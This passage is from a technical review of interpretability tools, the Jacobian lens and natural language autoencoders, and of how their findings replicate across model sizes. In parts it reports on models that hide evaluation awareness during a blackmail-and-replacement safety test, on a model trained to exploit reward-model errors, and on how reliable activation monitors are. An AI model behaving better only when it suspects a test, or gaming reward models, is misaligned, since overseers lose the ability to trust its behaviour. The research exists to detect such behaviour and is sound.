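| Association | An unnamed concept that a passage evokes | Low scores, but related words ranked high |
| Directed modulation | A concept the model has instructions to hold in mind | Moderate success |
| Verbal report | A change in the item the model names after a swap | Weak but positive |
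| Layer structure | Distinct bands of layers | Similar bands, but less clean |
| Multi-hop recall | A change in the answer after swapping the intermediate | Weak, and swapping the answer itself worked better |
| Poetry | A planned rhyme word | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Intermediate results | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated, namely that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives better access to it than the logit lens does. Nanda is only somewhat persuaded that the J-lens will help in audits and takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain.

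That conclusion seems to rest more on the Claude results than on the Qwen results. Multi-hop recall, poetry and arithmetic are the most direct tests for intermediate steps, and Nanda found them especially convincing in the Claude paper. In Qwen, all three were weak or failed. The multilingual result does support the claim, because an English word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer affected the output. The list of repeated experiments doesn't include the selectivity test, which the workspace interpretation depends on heavily.

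For multi-hop recall, Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might work out France and then Paris, or it might add a general direction for French things to a general direction for capitals. With the second method, the representations of "France" and "Paris" would overlap, and swapping either would have much the same effect. Anthropic's evidence against this shortcut in Claude is that swapping the intermediate took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer.

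One could test the explanation in Qwen with questions whose two steps have little in common, such as a spider and the number 8. It would also help to remove the part of the "France" vector that points towards "Paris" before making the swap. If the swap still changed the answer, the overlap couldn't be the reason. The comparison also needs to go layer by layer, because a total over all layers could hide an early advantage for the intermediate.

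Nanda attributes the failures on poetry and arithmetic to experimenter error or to Qwen being a weaker model. The second explanation is easy to check by limiting the tests to sums and couplets that Qwen gets right without writing out any steps. To check for experimenter error, anyone can now repeat the tests with the code Anthropic released alongside the paper.

The arithmetic result in Qwen has another possible explanation, which Nanda raises elsewhere in the review. Many models split numbers into single digits, so they have no token for "21" and the J-lens has no vector for it. If that is the problem in Qwen, the lens should work better on sums whose intermediate results have one digit. Researchers could also build a vector for "21" by averaging activations, which is how Anthropic confirmed its own arithmetic result.

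Results on poetry may depend on the model family. Earlier patching experiments found that Gemma 3 27B uses the newline to prepare a rhyme and that Qwen3-32B hardly does. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, includes one for Gemma 3 27B, so comparing the two models would take little work. If the same code found a planned rhyme in Gemma but not in Qwen, experimenter error probably wouldn't explain the failure in Qwen.

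The untidy layer structure may come partly from the lens. The same collection contains R-lenses, which follow the J-lens procedure but calculate the derivatives in a way meant to reduce the errors that build up over many layers. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the R-lens's developers found two or three distinct bands of layers where the J-lens had shown four or five. The R-lens also finds concepts much earlier. On one question about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. In Claude, the J-lens output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. Anthropic took this as a sign that the workspace starts later, but limits of the J-lens could account for some of that boundary.

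Nanda's team also found something new in Qwen, whose vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the J-lens on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text, and steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The finding is preliminary, because the team used two hand-picked prompts for each kind of text and hasn't ruled out that the steering simply damages the model. If the finding holds up, an open model's vocabulary will have helped the team see something that a lens limited to single English words could have missed.

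### What it costs to fit a lens

The expensive part of the method is the Jacobian. A backward pass runs the calculation of derivatives from the end of the network to the beginning, and each pass gives one row of the table for every layer at once. The number of rows equals the width of the residual stream, d_model, so fitting a lens takes

number of prompts × d_model backward passes

Nanda's team used 25 passages of 128 tokens instead of Anthropic's 1,000. With the widths listed in the public collection, the totals are:

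| Model | Width | Passes for 25 prompts | Passes for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2,560 | 64,000 | 2.6 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 102,400 | 4.1 million |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5,120 | 128,000 | 5.1 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (about 280B) | 4,096 | 102,400 | 4.1 million |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs no more passes than Qwen3.5-9B, although each pass takes more computing power. Using fewer prompts seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. According to Nanda, Anthropic's comparisons show that 10 prompts are almost as good as 1,000, and that even one gives a respectable lens. The team also fitted a lens for Qwen3.5-397B with four prompts, which took about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 processors. That lens did reasonably well, though the team didn't check it carefully.

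This makes the J-lens far easier to replicate than the cross-layer transcoder results, which first require training a large network for each model. Neuronpedia offers fitted lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is a Llama with 70 billion parameters. *jspace lenses* adds several more, including one for Gemma 4 12B.

### Replications on smaller models

The most detailed small-scale attempt is *JLence*, a code repository with experiments on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion, all run on one Apple computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. *JLence* implements the method from scratch, following a published description, and reports that five of six findings were reproduced. That count is generous, because one of the five is a check that the code calculates the lens correctly, and another is a set of anecdotes about what the models "want" or "fear".

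The readouts did replicate in smaller models. On a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, six layers before the logit lens did. "France" ranked just below it from the same layer onwards. This shows that both concepts are present, but not that the model computed "France" first. In the smallest Qwen model, "France" ranked first at layer 6 and "Paris" ranked close behind it from layer 7, which fits a two-step process a little better.

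*JLence* also swapped "France" for "China" and asked about the capital, language, continent and currency. The answers generally changed to match China, as they had in Claude. As a control, the author applied the same swap to a question about Germany, which it should have left alone:

| Model | Continent of France after the swap | Capital of Germany after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | "Asia", probability 0.70 | "Berlin" falls from 0.48 to 0.008 |
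| Qwen2.5-7B | "Asia", 0.90 | "Beijing" stays at about 0.005 |
| Gemma 2 9B | "Asia", 0.96 | "Beijing" rises to 0.72 |

In Gemma, the edit apparently replaced European countries in general with China. The swap has a real effect in all three models, but only the Qwen2.5-7B result is good evidence of a separate representation for France.

The selectivity finding did not replicate. In Gemma 2 9B, removing 40 J-space directions lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, and removing 40 random directions lowered it by 31.8%. On routine tasks, removing the random directions lowered performance by 42.9%, compared with 17.4% for the J-space directions. Swapping Spanish for French made the models call the passage French, as in Claude, but also continue it in French.

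*JLence* attributes this to size, arguing that smaller models use J-space directions for everything. The Germany control casts some doubt on this, since it held at 7 billion parameters and failed at 9 billion. The methods also differed. The Gemma test removed one fixed set of directions for all inputs, while Anthropic chose the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token. But a version of the test on the Qwen models used directions chosen for each input and also found no selective damage. For the language swap, Anthropic edited only the question's tokens, so a rerun would need to leave the passage unedited too. Lenses are now available for models with 70 billion parameters or more, so outsiders could test the size explanation directly.

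Another researcher tested whether still smaller models have a workspace, using Anthropic's code and thresholds fixed in advance. The researcher swapped the intermediate result in two-step questions that the models could answer, then checked whether the final answer changed to match. It never did in 22 attempts on two GPT-2 models, but it did in 32 of 73 attempts on three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. If GPT-2's true success rate were the same as Qwen3's, the probability of 22 failures in 22 attempts would be about three in a million.

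The highest rate, 18 of 37, came from a Qwen3 model with no assistant training. The researcher concludes that the workspace comes from modern pretraining, not from size or later training. The Qwen3 results do make it unlikely that assistant training is required. But GPT-2 may be a poor test case for the lens. In a separate replication, the J-lens predicted GPT-2 small's next token worse than the logit lens did at every layer tested, and more training text didn't help. A third researcher traced the problem in GPT-2 medium to a few directions that dominate the Jacobian. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_ℓ improved the lens at every layer and made it slightly better than the logit lens at layer 12. Repeating the GPT-2 swaps with this correction would show whether the model lacks the mechanism or the uncorrected lens failed to detect it.

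A swap can also fail because researchers make it at the wrong layers. *MicroLens* (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B on a task where the model has to give a word's opposite. Swapping "undue" for "rural" produced the answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. The lens couldn't read either word before those layers, and after them the tokens that follow had already picked up the original word. The swap couldn't work at any layer for "comfortable", because the lens first ranked that word in its top five at layer 23, after the later tokens had picked it up. Neuronpedia reports the opposite problem in small models, where swapping at too many layers easily pushes the output too far. A failed swap at one arbitrary range of layers is therefore weak evidence.

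### What the averaging selects

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the J-spaces of language and vision models match approximately after a rotation, and that the match extends to video models. This suggests that the J-lens picks up structure that very different models share, but it doesn't show that any of them uses that structure as a workspace. The paper also derives that a small change along a token's J-lens vector raises that token's score more, on average, than a change of the same size in any other direction. Steering towards a word with its J-lens vector should therefore work whether or not the model has a workspace.

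*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compared nine models that process both images and text, from the Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3 families. In all of them, the token the model would eventually produce became readable mainly within the layers the paper had identified as the workspace. This fits Anthropic's account, but a model's answer would probably become easier to read in later layers under almost any account.

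The lens's averaging causes a related problem. Suppose a feature makes "bank" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the J-lens won't show it, however much the model uses it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) develops this point and concludes that the lens favours features whose effects are coherent across positions and contexts. The theory doesn't determine whether these features form a global workspace, but it implies that some of the J-space's special properties could follow from how researchers select it, since directions with consistent effects on the output are likely to influence many tasks. Anthropic's finding that routine tasks don't depend on the J-space is harder to explain this way, which is another reason the failure to reproduce that finding in small models matters.

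Averaging may also blur the signal. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the largest derivatives come from a small share of the pairs of positions in a text. It treats the other pairs as noise and proposes fitting the lens only on the pairs with the largest derivatives.

Nanda expects the lens mostly to help auditors think of hypotheses, which they will then have to confirm by other means, and would like more data on how often it gives false alarms. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one way to test whether the lens helps in audits, using a model built for studying unspoken suspicions that it is being evaluated. The researchers add up the J-lens probabilities of a list of related words, taken from Gurnee and colleagues, and measure how well the total predicts the model's behaviour. They also take the range of layers from Anthropic's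 paper, so they can't tune that choice to get a better score.

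## Explaining activations in plain language: natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in several sentences, whereas the J-lens can only list single words. An NLA also needs far more compute than the J-lens, which takes little to fit. Anthropic published the NLA method in May 2026, after using it in the safety audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also released code and trained NLAs for several open-weight models, which outsiders have used to test whether the descriptions are true.

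### Training by reconstruction

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser receives one residual stream vector, inserted into a fixed prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it. It doesn't see the text that produced the vector. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the pair in two stages:

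1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads the beginnings of many texts and guesses what a language model would be thinking about where each one stops. The verbaliser learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.
2. In reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation. It earns more reward for those that let the reconstructor build a closer match, while the reconstructor trains to reduce its error. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

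The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and h̄ is the average activation. Suppose a passage about dogs produces the activation (1, 0) and a passage about bread produces (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to it is 0.5. If the reconstructions are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), each squared error is 0.125, so the FVE is 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75. The FVE would be 0 if every reconstruction were the average, and 1 if every reconstruction were perfect.

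Now suppose the verbaliser writes "cats" whenever a passage is about dogs, and the reconstructor has learned to turn "cats" into (0.75, 0.25). The FVE is still 0.75, although the description is false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the text describes it correctly. A description can also name the right topic but include invented details that have little effect on the reconstruction.

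### Anthropic's tests on Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, with final FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8. They wrote five tests where they could predict something the activation should contain. Scores improved during training for all three models, but some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

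A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they don't show that NLAs reveal anything hidden. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar weakness in benchmarks for earlier methods of describing activations. A method could do well on those benchmarks without any access to the target model's internals.

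The better evidence comes from cases where a description led researchers to something they could check another way. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the language long before the model wrote any of it, as if the model were treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples.

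The team also returned to the rabbit couplet from the poetry experiments. The description of Opus 4.6's activation at the newline mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time. Replacing the newline activation outright had no effect in Opus 4.6, but in Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse". The Haiku result supports the original claim about planning without relying on a cross-layer transcoder.

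Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that descriptions often contain false statements. One description of the couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. On ordinary text, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about finer details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. They can check claims about the text against the text, but they have no such check for claims about the model's internal reasoning.

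### Unspoken evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, the model didn't blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

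To measure this more widely, the team took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model grade their NLA descriptions. The team counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for ordinary use of Claude.

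A transcript counts as aware if the grader flags any one of its 50 descriptions, so the measure is sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. The low rate in ordinary use suggests such errors are rare there, but they could be more common on text that looks like an exam.

It is also unclear whether the NLA measures recognition by the model being studied or by the verbaliser. One description counted as evidence of awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format". The verbaliser started as a copy of Opus 4.6 and may have learned about that benchmark in training, so it could add the name even if the activation encodes only a request to fix a bug.

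Two further experiments gave the expected results but don't remove this doubt. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tested, but it also removed clues that the verbaliser could have recognised. Steering Opus towards or away from evaluation awareness raised or lowered the measure accordingly on all six evaluations tested, but the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, so the verbaliser may have described the vector itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons; a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

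### The auditing game

The team also tested whether NLAs help an auditor. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. Haiku had learned about these errors from documents describing an invented Oxford study. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause of Haiku's odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

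Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the model's training data. When agents could search only the pretraining data, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs didn't help the agents find significantly more of the individual odd behaviours.

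The choice of layer mattered too. The team used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors. When an NLA was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, its explanations never mentioned reward models. An auditor who didn't already know what to look for could easily have chosen the wrong layer.

The verbaliser also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented study. After recognising a suspicious chocolate recipe, it could have produced the mention of the study from those weights. This may not matter to an auditor, because the clue is useful either way, but it weakens the evidence that the NLA decoded the hidden motive from the activation.

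### Multiplication in Qwen 2.5 7B

One outside researcher used the released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B to study how the model multiplies. Asked for 7 × 24, Qwen correctly produced 168, one digit at a time. The description for each digit mentioned a different problem, whose answer had the right digit in the right place:

| Digit produced | Problem in the description |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 12 = 108 |
| 6 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
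| 8 | 12 × 14 = 168 |

Across all the problems tested, the digit matched in 90.5% of cases, compared with 15% for shuffled pairs. This may be evidence of Qwen's method, but the verbaliser can also do arithmetic and might have finished the calculation itself.

To check this, the researcher looked at harder problems where Qwen got a digit wrong. The verbaliser's description pointed to Qwen's wrong digit in 88 of 137 cases and to the correct digit in only one, so the verbaliser wasn't just working out the right answer. But it started as a copy of Qwen, so it could have made the same mistakes.

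Editing the descriptions worked less well. When the researcher changed the digit in a description and put the rebuilt activation into Qwen, the model produced the new digit only about 5% of the time. Members of Anthropic's interpretability team responded with patching experiments that suggest layer 20, where this NLA reads, is too early. Patching in another problem's activations at layer 20 rarely changed the answer, and the effect grew between layers 22 and 24. A linear probe at layer 20 identified Qwen's next digit only 51% of the time, though the digit was among its top three predictions 90% of the time.

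The activation therefore probably contained partial information about the digit, and the verbaliser may have done some of the remaining computation. The descriptions predicted Qwen's answers well, but the researcher still couldn't tell how Qwen multiplies.

### Carthage and the warm start

Because the warm start uses Claude's guesses, an NLA's descriptions might partly reflect what Claude expects a model to think. A team tested this by training new NLAs for Qwen 2.5 7B, using Anthropic's code but altering Claude's guesses. In the first experiment, every guess ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to add this sentence to every description, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. In another experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its guesses, and the share of descriptions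 mentioning the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

This is reassuring, but it was an easy test. Descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that never changes says nothing about the activation, so almost any other words would earn more reward. False statements that vary with the text are harder to remove because they can help the reconstructor. The team therefore had Claude write guesses that were related to each text but false:

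| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed most of the gap in reconstruction, but almost all of the second NLA's claims stayed false. It also made the ordinary NLA less truthful. Reconstruction probably improved despite the false claims partly because even the false guesses usually quoted the text's last word correctly. The part of a description about the last token seems to carry most of the information needed for reconstruction, and an NLA whose warm start used only that part reached an FVE of 0.67.

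### False details in Qwen 3.6 27B

Another researcher trained an NLA for Qwen 3.6 27B, and its FVE rose from 0.185 to 0.413. A language model acting as judge found that about 90% of the NLA's specific claims, such as names, numbers and quotations, had no support in the source text. Ten judges compared descriptions from before and after training and preferred the later ones only 54.5% of the time, which could be due to chance.

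An FVE of 0.413 is low for this model. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, reports a run in which FVE rose from 53% to about 78%. Checking the claims in that better NLA's explanations would help show whether the false details come from poor training.

The reconstructor apparently relied heavily on names, numbers and quotations that were mostly wrong. When the researcher replaced them all with others of the same kind, FVE fell by 0.219. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping those details lowered it by only 0.072.

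The researcher then added a second reward, based on the share of names and numbers in the description that also appeared in the source text. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42. This suggests that an NLA can become more truthful without reconstructing activations less accurately. But the reward only checks for matching strings, so a verbaliser could earn it by repeating a name from the source in a false sentence.

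Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, also changed what the training rewards. Their system reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction. It recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the details than the strongest alternative. Both approaches need a text to check against, so neither directly rewards true statements about a model's plans or suspicions.

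### Testing one claim at a time

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from the released Qwen 2.5 7B NLA. Only about 2% of 1,517 changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound because the test also failed, in most cases, to detect a topic that the activation was known to encode.

This is compatible with the Qwen 3.6 experiment, where replacing details did a lot of damage, because that experiment replaced all of them at once. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the effect of small edits in a Qwen 2.5 7B NLA. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the true activation. An edit had to change about 62 tokens to move the reconstruction by 22 degrees.

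Denamganaï also used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human monitor choosing between two descriptions. It selected the correct description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed in a single claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", it selected the correct description only 60.2% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval included 50%.

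This test assumes that the original description is true. The warm-start experiment suggests that most specific claims from an NLA of this size are false. If so, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, and even a perfect monitor would have done no better than chance on them. The 60.2% figure may therefore underestimate how well the reconstructor recognises true claims.

### Faults of the method and faults of scale

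Dingeto points out that at any scale, the NLA reward does not depend on whether a description is true, because two descriptions that lead to the same reconstruction earn the same reward even if one is false. How often an NLA makes false claims could still depend on the model. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were true far more often than those of the retrained Qwen 2.5 7B NLA, even though the Opus NLA had a lower FVE (0.61 compared with 0.70). But the two studies used different texts, judges and scoring rules, so model size may explain only part of the difference.

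Verbalisers may be more accurate on larger models. Dingeto found that probes recovered specific facts from Qwen's activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the general topic. If larger models keep more of those facts in their activations, their verbalisers would probably invent fewer.

A test on school competition problems gives limited support for this. The researchers had three models answer without writing out any steps, then looked for signs of the reasoning in the NLA descriptions. The descriptions for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B were about equally good, and much better than those for Qwen 2.5 7B. But even they rarely showed a coherent solution.

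The same study gives a reason to be cautious about steering with edited descriptions. On 65 problems where Gemma's description seemed to reveal something irrelevant or mistaken, the researchers edited it out and steered with the difference vector. This corrected 11 answers, but using the vector from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. Anthropic compared its edits with random vectors in one experiment, but vectors from unrelated edits would be a stricter control.

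Other faults could get worse as models get larger. A more capable verbaliser can better guess what a model would plausibly be thinking, which would make its false statements harder to notice. Larger models will also need more compute. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma 3 27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and describing one activation takes about 500 tokens.

A stricter version of Denamganaï's test could help separate the effects of method and scale. Anthropic could take descriptions from its Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 NLAs, keep only the claims that the source text confirms, write a false alternative of the same length for each, and measure how often the true version gives the better reconstruction. The reconstructor should be trained separately from the verbaliser, because Dingeto found that pairs trained together on synthetic data developed private codes,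 in which false wording carried information that only the paired reconstructor could use. If the rate stayed near 50% at every model size, scale wouldn't be solving the problem, but if it rose steadily with size, small NLAs would be a poor guide to large ones.

The three NLAs would need comparable training, which Anthropic's current ones didn't have. As a second test, training a large NLA from deliberately false guesses would show whether reinforcement learning corrects false statements in a large model any better than it did in Qwen.

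Claims about a model's hidden reasoning need a different test, in which researchers know the answer because they trained it into the model. They could train two copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have different secret goals, give both the same prompt, and read their activations with the NLA already released for the original model. The prompt and the verbaliser would be identical, so only the activations could reveal which goal each copy had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of the same model, so this should be feasible without training a new NLA.

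## Which kinds of claim carried across model sizes

False NLA descriptions could come from the method itself or from the small models that outsiders have tested it on. A similar doubt affects all seven cases.

| Claim | Kind | Original model | Replication models | What held | What did not | Main difference left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular attention heads continue repeated text and pick the right name | Mechanism | Two-layer transformers; GPT-2 small | Pythia and Qwen2.5, up to about 7B | The kinds of head involved and when they form | Which heads and layers matter; induction heads as the main source of in-context learning | Attention type and training data |
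| Networks store features in overlapping directions, which makes neurons hard to read | Mechanism | Toy network | Mainly Qwen models of 32B and 35B | Overlap is still likely in the residual stream | Overlap as the reason neurons looked unreadable | What counts as one role for a neuron |
| SAEs find readable features that can steer a model | Method, existence | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3.1-8B | Multilingual features; steering | Reliable labels; clear differences between related features | Size of the SAE; which model wrote the labels |
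| A model picks a rhyme word at the newline and writes towards it | Mechanism | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma, Qwen and Llama, 0.6B to 70B | Use of the newline to carry a rhyme, in two Gemma models | A specific planned word that also shapes the line | Model family; how researchers found the features |
| A model detects and names an injected concept about 20% of the time | Existence, rate | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Qwen, Llama, Gemma and others, up to 405B | Reports that something is unusual | Reliable naming; the rate | Post-training; layer and strength of injection |
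| A small set of concepts acts as a shared workspace | Method, mechanism | Several Claude models | Qwen 3.6 27B; smaller Qwen and Gemma models | Readable intermediate concepts; some swaps | Selective damage to flexible reasoning; rhyme and arithmetic steps | How researchers chose directions and layers |
| Written descriptions reveal what an activation contains | Method, usefulness | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Qwen, Gemma and Llama, 7B to 70B | Reconstruction of activations | Truth of most specific statements | Training of the NLA; texts and judges |

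Method claims carried best across model sizes. Whenever a company introduced a tool, outsiders got recognisable results from it in another model. But this is a fairly easy test to pass, since a tool can produce readable output even from a random network. Mechanism claims tended to hold in outline but not in detail, and rates varied too much with the model and protocol to count as replicated. Claims about usefulness have been tested least across sizes. For example, Anthropic ran its NLA auditing game on Haiku 3.5, but none of these studies gave the same audit to a small model and a large one.

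### Five ways two mechanisms can match

Several entries under "what held" are partial matches. Trott's standards for calling two mechanisms the same help describe these matches. The standards draw on how neuroscientists compare cells in different brains, and the seven cases include an example of each.

| Axis | Two mechanisms match if they | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | Name-mover heads copy the right name in Pythia models of very different sizes |
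| Developmental | form at a similar point in training | Induction heads appear after a few billion tokens in Anthropic's models and in Pythia |
| Positional | sit in the same layer or at the same relative depth | Injection worked best two-thirds of the way through Claude, but a quarter of the way through Llama 3.1 405B |
| Relational | connect to other components in the same way | Induction heads read from previous-token heads |
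| Configurational | occupy a similar region of weight or activation space | The J-spaces of language and vision models roughly match after a rotation |

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on Pythia's previous-token heads. For head h and a sentence of n tokens, the score is

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Here A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of token i's attention that goes to the token before it. If the shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8. Trott scored every head at 16 points in each of the 36 training runs.

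A single curve based only on the number of training steps explained 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. The growth curves of two runs had an average correlation of 0.99 if the models were the same size and 0.95 if they weren't. Scores rose faster and peaked higher in larger models. The layer where the heads formed was less predictable. Even in the smallest model, it was layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

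Most of the seven cases lack this baseline because the researchers studied only one trained copy of each model. If a mechanism can appear in different layers in two separately trained copies of the same model, finding it in a different layer of a smaller model is weak evidence that size affects its location.

The experiment covers only simple heads in small models. As Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, it also measures only where the heads attend. Showing that the heads perform the same function would require an intervention, such as removing them.

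### Four explanations for a mismatch

When a small model gives a different result from Claude, the cause could be model size, post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), a worse interpretability tool or a change in the protocol. To separate these causes, an experiment has to vary one and hold the others roughly fixed.

The best evidence that model size matters comes from the "a" or "an" task, which Hanna and Ameisen gave to five models from one family. In the 14-billion-parameter model, many features for the planned word were active whether or not the model chose "an" correctly. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer of these features active when they failed than when they succeeded, and the two smallest models seldom had any. Each model needed its own transcoders, so differences between the transcoders could explain some of this pattern. But the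 larger models also chose "an" correctly more often, which can be measured without transcoders.

Size alone doesn't explain the poetry results, since Gemma 3 27B used the newline and the slightly larger Qwen3-32B did not. Ma and Rui's probe results also varied by family. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the rhyme may have been no easier to read at the newline than at the next token, while Gemma 3 showed a clear difference at every size.

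The effect of post-training is easiest to isolate in the introspection experiments on OLMo. Besides comparing the released versions, Macar and colleagues ran preference training themselves, starting from the stage before it. At that stage, the model reported injections 11.5 percentage points more often on control trials than on real ones. After they trained it on 5,000 pairs of replies, it reported them 14.4 points more often on real trials. Shuffling the preferences left a difference of only 0.6 points, and reversing them made the model report injections 21.8 points more often on control trials. Since the model's size and pretraining stayed the same, the preference training must have caused the change. Removing any one type of data did not eliminate the effect, so no particular subject matter was essential.

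Training can also make up for small size. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model initially passed an injection test in 1 of 240 trials. After training on the task, it scored 85% on concepts it hadn't seen in training, with no false positives in 60 controls. This provides little evidence about whether the ability would arise without such training.

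None of this shows that post-training explains the gap between Claude and other models. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* favours that explanation for its null result, but accepts that other differences, such as the injection software, could be the cause. Bamdad's *Same size, different mind* compared two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. The coding version named the injected concept in 5 of 216 trials, while the chat version never did. If their success rates were the same, all five successes would come from the same model about 6% of the time. The coding version also had a lot of extra pretraining on code, so post-training isn't the only difference between them.

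The quality of the tool can matter a lot, and Jacopin's comparison of two cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-0.6B isolated its effect well. For NLAs, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changed the training signal. An ordinary NLA's reconstructor makes one best guess at the activation. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits 0 three quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. The best single guess for either description is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so the usual reward is the same for both.

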